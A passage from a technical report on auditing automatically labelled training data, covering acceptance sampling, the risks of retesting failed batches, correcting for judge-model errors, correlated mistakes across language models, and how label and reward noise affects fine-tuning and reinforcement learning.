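| | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double, both samples finished | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
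| Double, stopped once the batch must fail | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, no cap | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, capped | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Estimate, assuming the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Estimate, assuming the unacceptable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

Nearly all the audits rejected CoNLL 2003, whose error rate is above the unacceptable limit in both the relaxed and strict settings. Under the relaxed limits, most plans usually accepted IMDB. Under the strict limits, IMDB's 2.01% error rate falls in the indifference zone, so the decisions were mixed and even the capped sequential plan needed 462 checks.

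The paper gives β as 10% for the strict limits and 20% for the relaxed ones, but its single-sample sizes match 5% and 10%. With a β of 20%, the relaxed plan would need only about 226 checks. The figure of 620 checks for uncapped sequential sampling on IMDB is probably the result of a fault in the simulation, because Wald's formula gives about 165 for that error rate but agrees well with the 627 under the strict limits.

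Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can halve the number of checks with the same statistical guarantees. The saving comes almost entirely from stopping early. For IMDB under the relaxed limits, a single-sample plan, which can't stop early, takes 305 checks, more than the 260 needed for an estimate to within two points. The guarantees also differ, since an estimate shows how bad a rejected batch is and an accept-or-reject plan doesn't. The capped sequential plan is the best choice here for a developer who mostly expects clearly good or clearly bad batches.

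### Testing again until a batch passes

After a rejection, the developer usually revises the prompt, relabels the batch and tests it again. If the revision doesn't help, each new test gives the bad batch another chance to pass. With k tests on separate random samples, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Under the 306-item plan, a batch with 5% errors has a 10% chance of passing the first test. Its chance of passing at least once rises to 19% after two tests, 27% after three and 65% after ten. Ten tests would be a lot in a factory, but they are more practical with automated annotation because a model can relabel a batch overnight.

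*RoboInter* (2026), a dataset for training robots to handle objects, shows how this can happen. New annotators checked 50 language annotations from each of 100 subsets, and subsets with less than 90% valid annotations went back for re-annotation. Every subset had passed after four rounds. A subset with 15% errors has a 22% chance of passing one check, but a 63% chance of passing at least one of four if re-annotation changes nothing. Re-annotation probably removed many errors, so the real risk was lower, but a pass on the fourth attempt is still weaker evidence of quality than a pass on the first.

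One safeguard is to fix the number of tests in advance and design the plan for all of them together. Darmawan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) do this for measured quantities in manufacturing in *Innovative Quality Determination by Integrating Process Incapability Index into Variable Sampling Plan*, on the cautious assumption that rework improves nothing. The same idea works for counts of wrong labels. If the developer allows three tests, each may accept a batch with 5% errors at most 3.45% of the time, which limits the overall chance of accepting it to 1 − (1 − 0.0345)³, or 10%. The smallest plan that meets this limit checks 192 pairs per test and accepts the batch if no more than four are wrong. A batch with 2% errors then fails all three tests only 4% of the time. On average, it takes about 280 checks, compared with about 560 for a batch with 5% errors.

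Some industries make the retest stricter than the first test. For drug manufacturing, ECA's *Exceeding the AQL Limits in the 100% visual Inspection* recommends inspecting the entire batch again, tightening the limit for the second sample, allowing at most two repetitions and recording all of them. For semiconductors, the US military specification *MIL-PRF-19500P* lets a maker resubmit a failed lot once, after tracing the failures to a defect that rescreening can remove and rescreening the whole lot. The second sample must be twice as large, and no further failures are allowed.

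For a labelling pipeline, this means finding out why the labels were wrong and rerunning the whole batch, not just correcting the errors reviewers found. Each retest also needs a new random sample, because the old sample, once corrected, will pass even if the rest of the batch is still wrong.

Repeated testing also distorts the error rate that the developer reports afterwards. For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of images of damaged infrastructure, reviewers rejected eight of 15 batches on first review, and the vendor re-annotated or corrected them. The published error rates come from the last audit before each batch's approval. They are probably somewhat too low, because batches were approved only after an audit with a good result. Under the 306-item plan, for example, a batch with 5% errors can pass only if the error rate in its sample is 3.3% or less. A developer who wants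 to publish an error rate should therefore draw another random sample after acceptance and report the result, even if it is worse.

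## Can a second model replace part of the human checking?

Every check in these sampling plans takes a person's time. A developer could instead have a judge model review all 900,000 resolved pairs and accept or reject the pipeline's label on each. This is cheap, but the judge makes mistakes too, so the share of labels it accepts may differ from the pipeline's accuracy.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

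Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let θ be the share of the pipeline's labels that are right. If the judge accepts a share s of the right labels (its sensitivity) and a share a of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate), it accepts a share

q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

of all labels, and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − a) / (s − a).

Suppose the pipeline is right on 98% of pairs, and the judge accepts 95% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 93.7% of all labels. Treating that figure as the pipeline's accuracy would put its error rate at 6.3%, about three times the true rate of 2%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives the true accuracy, (0.937 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 98%.

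In practice nobody knows s and a, so people have to check some of the labels that the judge reviewed. Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate:

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)²

Here M is the number of judge verdicts, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong labels that people checked. Running the judge on more pairs shrinks only the first term. All three terms grow as the gap between s and a shrinks. The table assumes that people check 1,000 random labels, about 20 of them wrong, and that s stays at 95%.

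| Wrong labels the judge accepts (a) | All labels it accepts (q) | Share of its verdicts that are right | 95% margin for the pipeline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3% | 94.9% | ±1.6 points |
| 30% | 93.7% | 94.5% | ±2.1 points |
| 60% | 94.3% | 93.9% | ±4.0 points |
| 80% | 94.7% | 93.5% | ±9.2 points |
| 90% | 94.9% | 93.3% | ±27 points |

The judge's accuracy barely changes from the first row to the last, although in the last row it hardly distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. Even in the first row, the judge is hardly worth using, because the same 1,000 human checks, used directly, give a margin of ±0.9 points.

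The correction can also produce impossible results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that judges whether pairs of items from different reviews are similar. The classifier wrongly marks about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar, so whenever it marks less than that share of all pairs as similar, the corrected share is negative and the paper sets it to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. This kind of correction could not help there, because it only rescales the judge's count, which was zero.

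The developer also cannot safely borrow s and a from another project. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of rates for several models assumes the judge treats them all alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges do not treat all models alike. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong.

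### Why an accurate judge may save nothing

Choi and colleagues compared this correction with direct human checking on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice benchmark they also used to test stratified audits. Eight models answered the questions and each judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairings and over 413,000 verdicts. For each pairing, the researchers divided the number of human labels that direct checking needs by the number needed to measure the judge's error rates, with both methods held to the same precision. The judge saves human labels only if this ratio, called label efficiency, is above 1.

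It exceeded 1 for six of the 56 pairings. Even those six results depend on ideal conditions, with unlimited free verdicts and a supply of right and wrong answers in the best proportions. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it did not exceed 1 for any pairing.

The judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of its label efficiency. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its label efficiency was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and had the highest label efficiency, 1.45, so using it would take about 31% fewer human labels than direct checking.

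GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 80.5% accurate, which is close to 84%. The 84% accuracy and the efficiency of 0.25 are consistent with a judge that accepts roughly 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker, so accepting all its answers would give a low accuracy, and a judge can reach 89% only by rejecting most of the wrong ones.

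Judge verdicts also cost money. Choi and colleagues estimate that, at October 2026 prices, the best of the six pairings pays off once a human label costs more than about 9 cents, and the worst once it costs more than $21.55.

Breaking even is harder still when the pipeline is right 98% of the time. By the same formula, a judge that accepts only 10% of the wrong labels would have to accept about 98.5% of the right ones.

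### Combining the judge's labels with people's

Rogan and Gladen's method uses the human labels only to measure the judge, although those labels are already an estimate of the pipeline's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them more directly. In the running example it works like this:

1. The judge reviews all 900,000 labels and accepts 93.7%.
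2. People check a random 1,000 of them and find 980 right.
3. The judge accepted 937 of those 1,000, so its average error is 93.7 − 98.0 = −4.3 points.
4. Subtracting that error from the judge's overall figure gives 93.7 + 4.3 = 98.0%.

Because the human sample is random, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its precision is another matter. A judge that often disagrees with people adds noise at step 3, and a later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

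estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average over the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the four-step procedure, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. Suppose people find that 975 of the 1,000 sampled labels are right, and the judge accepts 930 of the same 1,000. The judge's acceptance rate is 0.7 percentage points lower in the sample than in the whole set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many wrong labels. The best λ for this judge is about 0.22, so the estimate rises from 97.5% to 97.65%.

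| Method, with 1,000 human checks | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.80 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that tuning λ improves precision further. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With human votes for a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76–0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 0.27–0.30 wide with prediction-powered inference at the best λ.

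That is a large improvement on a bad method, but it doesn't show that the judges were useful. The textbook formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges in this test were weak, with s only 0.14 to 0.46 above a.

### How many human checks can a judge save?

The most that any unbiased method of this kind can do is stretch each human label by a factor of

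1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no labels. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.14, so it could replace 140 of 1,000 human checks.

With the same method and the error rates inferred above, Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 would also reduce the number of human labels needed by about 18%, instead of quadrupling it.

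Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge model can at best halve the number of human labels needed if it is wrong at least as often as the system it judges. To save more than half the labels for a pipeline with a 2% error rate, the judge would need an error rate below 2%. In their tests on two benchmarks, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half only when leading models judged a far weaker one. The limit matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

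Kim, whose 2026 paper treats model ratings as a supplement to human ones, turns the same relationship into a sample-size calculation. If a study would need n* human labels without a judge, and the judge labels N items, the number of human labels needed is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²).

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. More model ratings would barely reduce that number, because it can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60.

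A ρ² of 0.70 is hard to reach when errors are rare. For the pipeline with 2% errors, the judge would have to accept 99.5% of the correct labels and only 10% of the wrong ones. That judge would reduce 1,000 human checks to about 300. The developer also has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the human sample will be too small.

### Choosing which items people check

The sample for human review can favor texts the model is more likely to mislabel. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, had a model label each text and give its confidence. As human labels came in, they trained a second program to predict the model's error from that confidence, and gave texts with larger predicted errors a higher chance of human review. As in a stratified audit, they weighted each human label to account for the text's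 chance of selection.

One study used GPT-4o to help estimate five quantities from texts about politeness, global warming and politics. Combining the model's labels with 500 human labels gave estimates as precise as those from 650 to about 2,100 human labels alone. When the researchers picked texts uniformly and gave the model's labels full weight, the estimates were only as precise as those from about 420 to 810 human labels alone, so using the model sometimes made them less precise.

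Some of that difference comes from tuning λ, which only the first method did. The gain was also small for the two quantities that most resemble an error rate, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. For the left-leaning share, 500 labels were worth about 650 with the new method and 600 with uniform selection. For the right-leaning share, they were worth about 820 and 805. A developer who only wants the pipeline's overall error rate would therefore probably see a modest benefit. If the confidence estimates are badly wrong, the result could even be less precise than with uniform selection.

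Gligorić and colleagues also tried using the model's labels alone. When they estimated the link between certain words and a headline's stance on global warming, the 90% intervals never contained the value from the full human data, and the estimate had the wrong sign. Yet the model agreed with people more on this task than on the others, as measured by kappa.

### When models make the same mistakes

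A judge is most useful when it catches errors that the pipeline misses, but models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

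Models share some errors because certain wrong answers are easy for any model to choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by comparing each pair's shared errors with how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, shared errors were still more common than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. The adjustment discounts errors that many models make, but those harm the developer as much as any other shared error. Choosing a judge that writes differently from the pipeline's models may therefore help, though it won't make their errors independent.

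Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, as with the 21 judges of product descriptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority on 9.1% of items, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 votes.

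Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of items. Agreement with a person is therefore stronger evidence than agreement with another model.

In the running example, shared mistakes raise *a*, the share of wrong labels that the judge accepts. If the judge accepted only 5% of them, about 0.1% of the labels it approved would be wrong. If it accepted 60%, 1.3% of the approved labels would be wrong, not much better than the 2% the pipeline started with.

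The resolved pairs are particularly hard for a judge to check. If the pipeline resolves a pair only when its own models agree, the remaining errors are mostly ones those models share, and a judge with similar training is likely to share many of them. An estimate of a, the share of wrong labels the judge accepts, will therefore probably be too low if it comes from a benchmark or from pairs on which the models disagreed. People have to measure a on the resolved pairs, where 1,000 random checks find only about 20 wrong labels. If the judge accepts six of those 20, the 95% interval for a runs from 12% to 54%.

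## How much label error can training tolerate?

Some wrong labels will get through however the developer divides the checking between people and judge models. At an error rate of 2%, the 900,000 resolved pairs contain 18,000 wrong labels. Their effect on a model depends on their number, but more on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that sorts items into two classes. The learner has a finite list of N possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Each label has the same chance e, below one half, of being wrong, regardless of the item and independently of errors in the other labels.

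Suppose a rule is wrong on a share d of items. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share e of the labels. Every other rule disagrees more often, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of the rules. It only shrinks the gaps between them, by a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, and this leads to the theorem. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on less than a share ε of new items if the number of examples is at least

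2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

Compared with e = 0, noise multiplies the number of examples by 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Share of labels that are wrong (e) | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.09 |
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 25 |

By this measure, 900,000 pairs with 2% random errors are worth about 829,000 pairs without any.

The 1988 theorem alone doesn't justify these multiples, because training on clean labels takes far fewer examples than the formula gives at e = 0. A simpler argument shows that ln(N/δ)/ε clean examples are enough. With a million rules, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, that is about 1,700 examples, while the theorem requires 380,000 at 2% noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that Laird also derived a tighter bound, which grows with 1/ε like the clean-label bound. *Crowdsourced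 PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives bounds for clean and noisy labels that differ by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − 2e)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, which holds even for learners that run on quantum computers. All these bounds leave out constants, so the table shows how fast the number of examples needed grows, but not exactly how many noisy labels replace one clean label.

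In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained neural networks to read handwritten digits using 100 random labels for every correct one. The networks still read over 90% of new digits correctly. The right label remained the most common because the random labels were spread across all ten digits. Out of every 101 labels, the right digit got about 11 and each wrong digit about 10.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to such networks because it assumes enough examples to rule out every bad rule on the list, and a large network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. Angluin and Laird also prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible, even for rules that only require certain features to be present.

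### Errors with a pattern

Automated pipelines tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of item. For example, two models misread the surname "Taibout" because of a hyphen. With errors like these, the correct rule may no longer fit the labels best.

Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both of which truly belong to the class. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and has 60% wrong labels, and the second makes up 90% and has 48% wrong labels. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels. A rule that wrongly excludes the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner selects it even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

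The overall error rate can be much lower than that. Diochnos describes a learner that divides items into groups and gives every item in a group that group's most common label. An adversary who corrupts slightly more than half of the labels in a few groups can make the learner wrong on every item in them. The share of items it gets wrong is therefore almost twice the share of wrong labels.

Suppose the developer's 18,000 wrong labels are all on answers with converted units, and make up 51% of the labels on such answers. The corpus then contains about 35,300 of these pairs, and a model that learns the majority label will misjudge all of them. A 2% label error rate would therefore lead the model to misjudge 3.9% of the corpus. Labelling another million pairs with the same pipeline would not help, because the new labels would have the same fault.

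| How a 2% error rate arises | Result with enough training data |
|---|---|
| Every label has a 2% chance of being wrong | The model learns the right rule and needs about 1.09 times as much data |
| Some kinds of item have more errors, but always fewer than half | The model can still learn the right rule, but needs more data for the worst kinds |
| In some kinds of item, most labels are wrong | The model learns the wrong label for those kinds, up to almost 4% of items |

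Diochnos also presents a result by Robert Sloan about an adversary who can choose whether to corrupt a label, but only on randomly selected items. The learner then needs no more examples than it would with random errors. An adversary who can choose which items to mislabel does much more damage, and a pipeline that consistently mislabels certain kinds of items has the same effect.

An audit can give some warning of this. In 1,000 random checks, reviewers will find about 20 wrong labels, and they can note the topic of each and why the pipeline got it wrong. If 12 of the 20 involve units, the developer should draw a larger sample of questions with units. Twenty mistakes scattered across topics are reassuring, though they don't rule out a small topic where most labels are wrong.

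### Fine-tuning on labelled text

In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) studied ordinary supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce the labels. They fine-tuned a small Russian language model on three sets of labelled text. To find likely errors, they trained the model on three quarters of the training data at a time and had it predict the labels of the remaining quarter. They removed the items whose labels the model confidently contradicted and trained again. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random.

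The scores are average F1 over the classes, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Training items | Removed | All items kept | Suspect items removed | Random items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.75% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable Russian | 8,524 | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |

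On the largest dataset, removing the suspect labels made no meaningful difference. Shevchenko and Bruches conclude that the model can tolerate a few errors when trained on plenty of data, as the theory predicts for random noise.

The evidence is weak, though. Nobody checked whether the suspect labels were wrong, and a model's predictions also differ from correct labels on difficult items. The experiment compares keeping these items with removing them, but correcting them might have worked better than either. The test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so a model that had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes would have scored higher by repeating them. The improvement on the smallest dataset is about four of roughly 290 test items, which could easily be due to chance.

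Reward models have a similar problem. They learn from labels which of two responses is better, and developers then use their scores to train another model. According to the theory, random errors in the labels mean that a reward model needs more labels. But if the labels consistently favour long answers, the reward model will probably learn to favour them too, and the model trained on its scores will learn to write them.

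### Learning from imperfect rewards

A developer could also use the question-and-answer pairs for reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a checker rewards those with the right answer, and training makes similar responses more likely. If the checker makes mistakes, it will reward some wrong responses and fail to reward some right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such mistakes only slow learning down or change its outcome. Let p be the share of the model's responses to a question that are wrong. The checker rewards right responses with probability s, its sensitivity, and wrong ones with probability a, its false-positive rate. The argument then has three steps:

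1. The average reward is s(1 − p) + ap.
2. GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each response by how far its reward is above or below the average for its group, divided by the standard deviation σ. On average, a right response scores p(s − a)/σ and a wrong one scores −(1 − p)(s − a)/σ.
3. The gap between these scores is (s − a)/σ. Training moves the model towards the responses that score higher, and for a step size η, p changes at a rate of −η × (s − a)/σ × p²(1 − p)².

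Everything in the last expression except s − a is positive, so the sign of s − a determines the direction of learning. Wrong responses die out if it is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, the model drifts. The size of s − a affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when s − a is 0.5. If the pipeline in the running example served as the checker, s − a would be 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89.

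The expression also shows that a model cannot learn from a question it always gets wrong (p = 1), because there are no right responses to reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on code generation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems, using unit tests to decide whether each program was correct. They changed the verdicts at random, independently for each program. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

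| Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | s − a | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved clearly whenever s − a was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was just below zero. These results support the claim about direction well. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too short to test whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. After two passes, even the mildest noise left the model 2.2 points behind.

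The kind of error also matters. In the two settings where s − a was 0.3, the model learned more from a checker that rejected most correct programs than from one that accepted most incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues' formula for late training predicts the opposite, although they cite this result as support for it. Their formula for the speed of learning fits better, since (s − a)/σ at the model's starting accuracy is about 1.6 for the strict checker and 0.7 for the lenient one. This gives developers a reason to prefer strictness when they set a pipeline's acceptance threshold.

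The claim that noise affects only how fast the model learns also depends on the training method. Many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, but the experiment left this penalty out. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, the share of wrong responses settles at a level above zero that depends on s − a, so a noisier checker leaves the model less accurate however long training lasts.

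### Wrong answers that were right

In the code experiment, the checker's mistakes changed from one program to the next, whereas with a wrong answer in a training set, the checker repeats the same mistake every time the question comes up. Some earlier experiments suggested that even repeated mistakes do little harm. In one of them, a model trained entirely on wrong answers to maths problems came within 5% of a model trained on correct answers.

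Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined that experiment's data in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The supposedly wrong answers were outputs of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed from the reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that eight of the 20 they checked were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checking program did not recognise a correct answer in a different format.

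They then cleaned the data in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with this list.
3. A judge model, GPT-5, looked for matches that the program had missed because of formatting.
4. People inspected 100 random cases. When they found mistakes by the judge, Zhu and Kang revised its prompt, ran it again and drew a new sample.

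After two rounds of revision, the judge made no mistakes on the final 100 cases, so by the 3/n rule its error rate was probably below 3%.

The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Zhu and Kang say that at least 16% of the original answers were correct, and the true share may be higher. If the true share were exactly 16.4%, the chance of finding eight or more correct answers among 20 would be about 1%. The judge could compare answers only with GPT-5 Pro's list, so it might have missed valid answers that were not on the list. Any correct answers left in the "wrong" set would make wrong answers look less harmful than they are.

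Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set and on correct answers. They report differences in accuracy as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points. Training on only wrong answers lowered accuracy by 9.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and by 8.5% and 10.0% on two groups of competition problems. That model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When 10% of the training answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

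The model being trained had produced these wrong answers itself, so it was unusually likely to give them again. As a result, it earned 149% more reward on average from them than from the correct answers.

Changing the training method didn't help much either. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO on data where half of the answers were wrong, and all five did 3.1–7.3% worse than training on clean data. One of them was designed to correct for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rates, but it assumes that errors are random and the errors in this data were not.

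Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. They took 600 training items from BIRD, a set of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should retrieve the answer. One author corrected the items and a second checked the corrections. They changed 372 items (62%). Models trained on the original items were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The models ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the harm was not limited to small models.

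Zhu and Kang tested on a separate set of 498 BIRD questions that others had corrected. Almost a third had needed correction. A model tested on the uncorrected version might have earned credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes, which would have made the benefit of clean training data harder to see.

### Why some models tolerate more

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more encouraging result with a similar kind of error. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer, and usually trained on 2,048 questions. They used Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and problems about graphs (networks of connected points).

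Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the training answers wrong as they did with clean data. Qwen models kept improving in maths and science with up to 70% wrong answers. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once half of the answers were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had already learned. The Qwen models had seen much more maths, and some needed very little further training. One gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from eight practice questions. When 70% of 2,048 answers are wrong, about 614 are still correct, which is more than enough for a model that can learn from eight.

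Llama's rewards during maths training rose almost equally fast however many of the training answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. Its written reasoning also often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was right. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama model further on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of maths text, followed by worked solutions. After this preparation, the model improved even when 70% of the training answers were wrong. Preparing it with worked solutions alone was not enough.

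These findings conflict with Zhu and Kang's less than they seem to. Zhu and Kang measured how much performance was lost by training on noisy labels. Rahman and colleagues judged whether results with noisy labels stayed close to results with clean ones. Some models in the Rahman experiments gained 30 points, so a loss of 1.5 points would still count as close.

The problem that Zhu and Kang found could also affect this experiment. If an answer key omits a valid answer, or the checker doesn't recognise its format, that answer may well be the model's most common "wrong" one. Some of the 70% counted as wrong may therefore have been correct, and the models may tolerate somewhat less label error than the result suggests.

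### Random rewards and wrong answer keys

Calculating s and a separately for each question mostly resolves the remaining conflict between the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, where learning succeeds whenever s − a is positive, and the damage that Zhu and Kang measured. Suppose the checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random in one training run, and in a second run, the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions.

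| | 10% of verdicts reversed | 10% of answer keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions affected | All, slightly | One in ten, completely |
| Right responses rewarded on an affected question | 90% | None |
| Wrong responses rewarded on an affected question | 10% | All that match the wrong key |
| s − a on an affected question | 0.8 | Zero or negative |
| Effect of more responses to the question | The errors average out | The same error repeats |

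In the first run, the labels on every question train the model toward the right answer, only a little more slowly. In the second, the labels are perfect on nine questions in ten, but on the tenth they train the model toward a particular wrong answer. The average of s − a over all questions is positive in both runs, so it doesn't show that s − a is negative on a tenth of the questions in the second run.

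A model that learns a general method from the correctly labelled questions may do well on new questions despite a few wrong labels, but one that mostly memorises answers learns the wrong ones as readily as the right ones. This would explain why tolerance for label error varied so much between the models that Rahman and colleagues tested.

A wrong key does the most harm when the model is already inclined to give that answer. If the model never gives it, no response earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If half of the model's wrong responses match the key, s − a is −0.5 on that question. This is a particular risk with automated annotation because models tend to make the same mistakes, so a wrong answer that the pipeline accepts is probably one that the trained model is also inclined to give.

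Arbitrary answers can also do damage when there are enough of them. Zhu and Kang also trained a model with random whole numbers as the answers, and its accuracy fell 6.7–27.8% below its starting level. One likely reason is that a lucky guess has a large effect on the model under GRPO. If only one response in a group of 16 happens to match, it scores almost four standard deviations above the group's average.

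Wrong keys are the more realistic concern for the million pairs. Of the 802,000 pairs that the pipeline labels "correct", about 10,000 have a wrong answer. If the developer uses the accepted pairs for reinforcement learning, about 1.2% of the questions will have a wrong key every time the model sees them.

### What happens near 2%?

None of these reinforcement-learning results covers an error rate as low as 2%. Zhu and Kang's figures for wrong answers start at 10%, and the mildest noise in *Rate or Fate?* reversed 10% of the verdicts on correct programs and 20% of those on incorrect ones. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model flagged 3.75% of the labels in the cleanest dataset, but nobody knows how many of those labels were wrong.

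If the loss shrinks in proportion to the error rate, the 1.5-point loss at 10% noise would fall to 0.3 points at 2%. The database experiment gives a similar figure, with a loss of 5.7–12.1 points at 62% noise scaling down to 0.2–0.4 points at 2%. Both figures are rough guesses, because the loss may not be proportional to the error rate.

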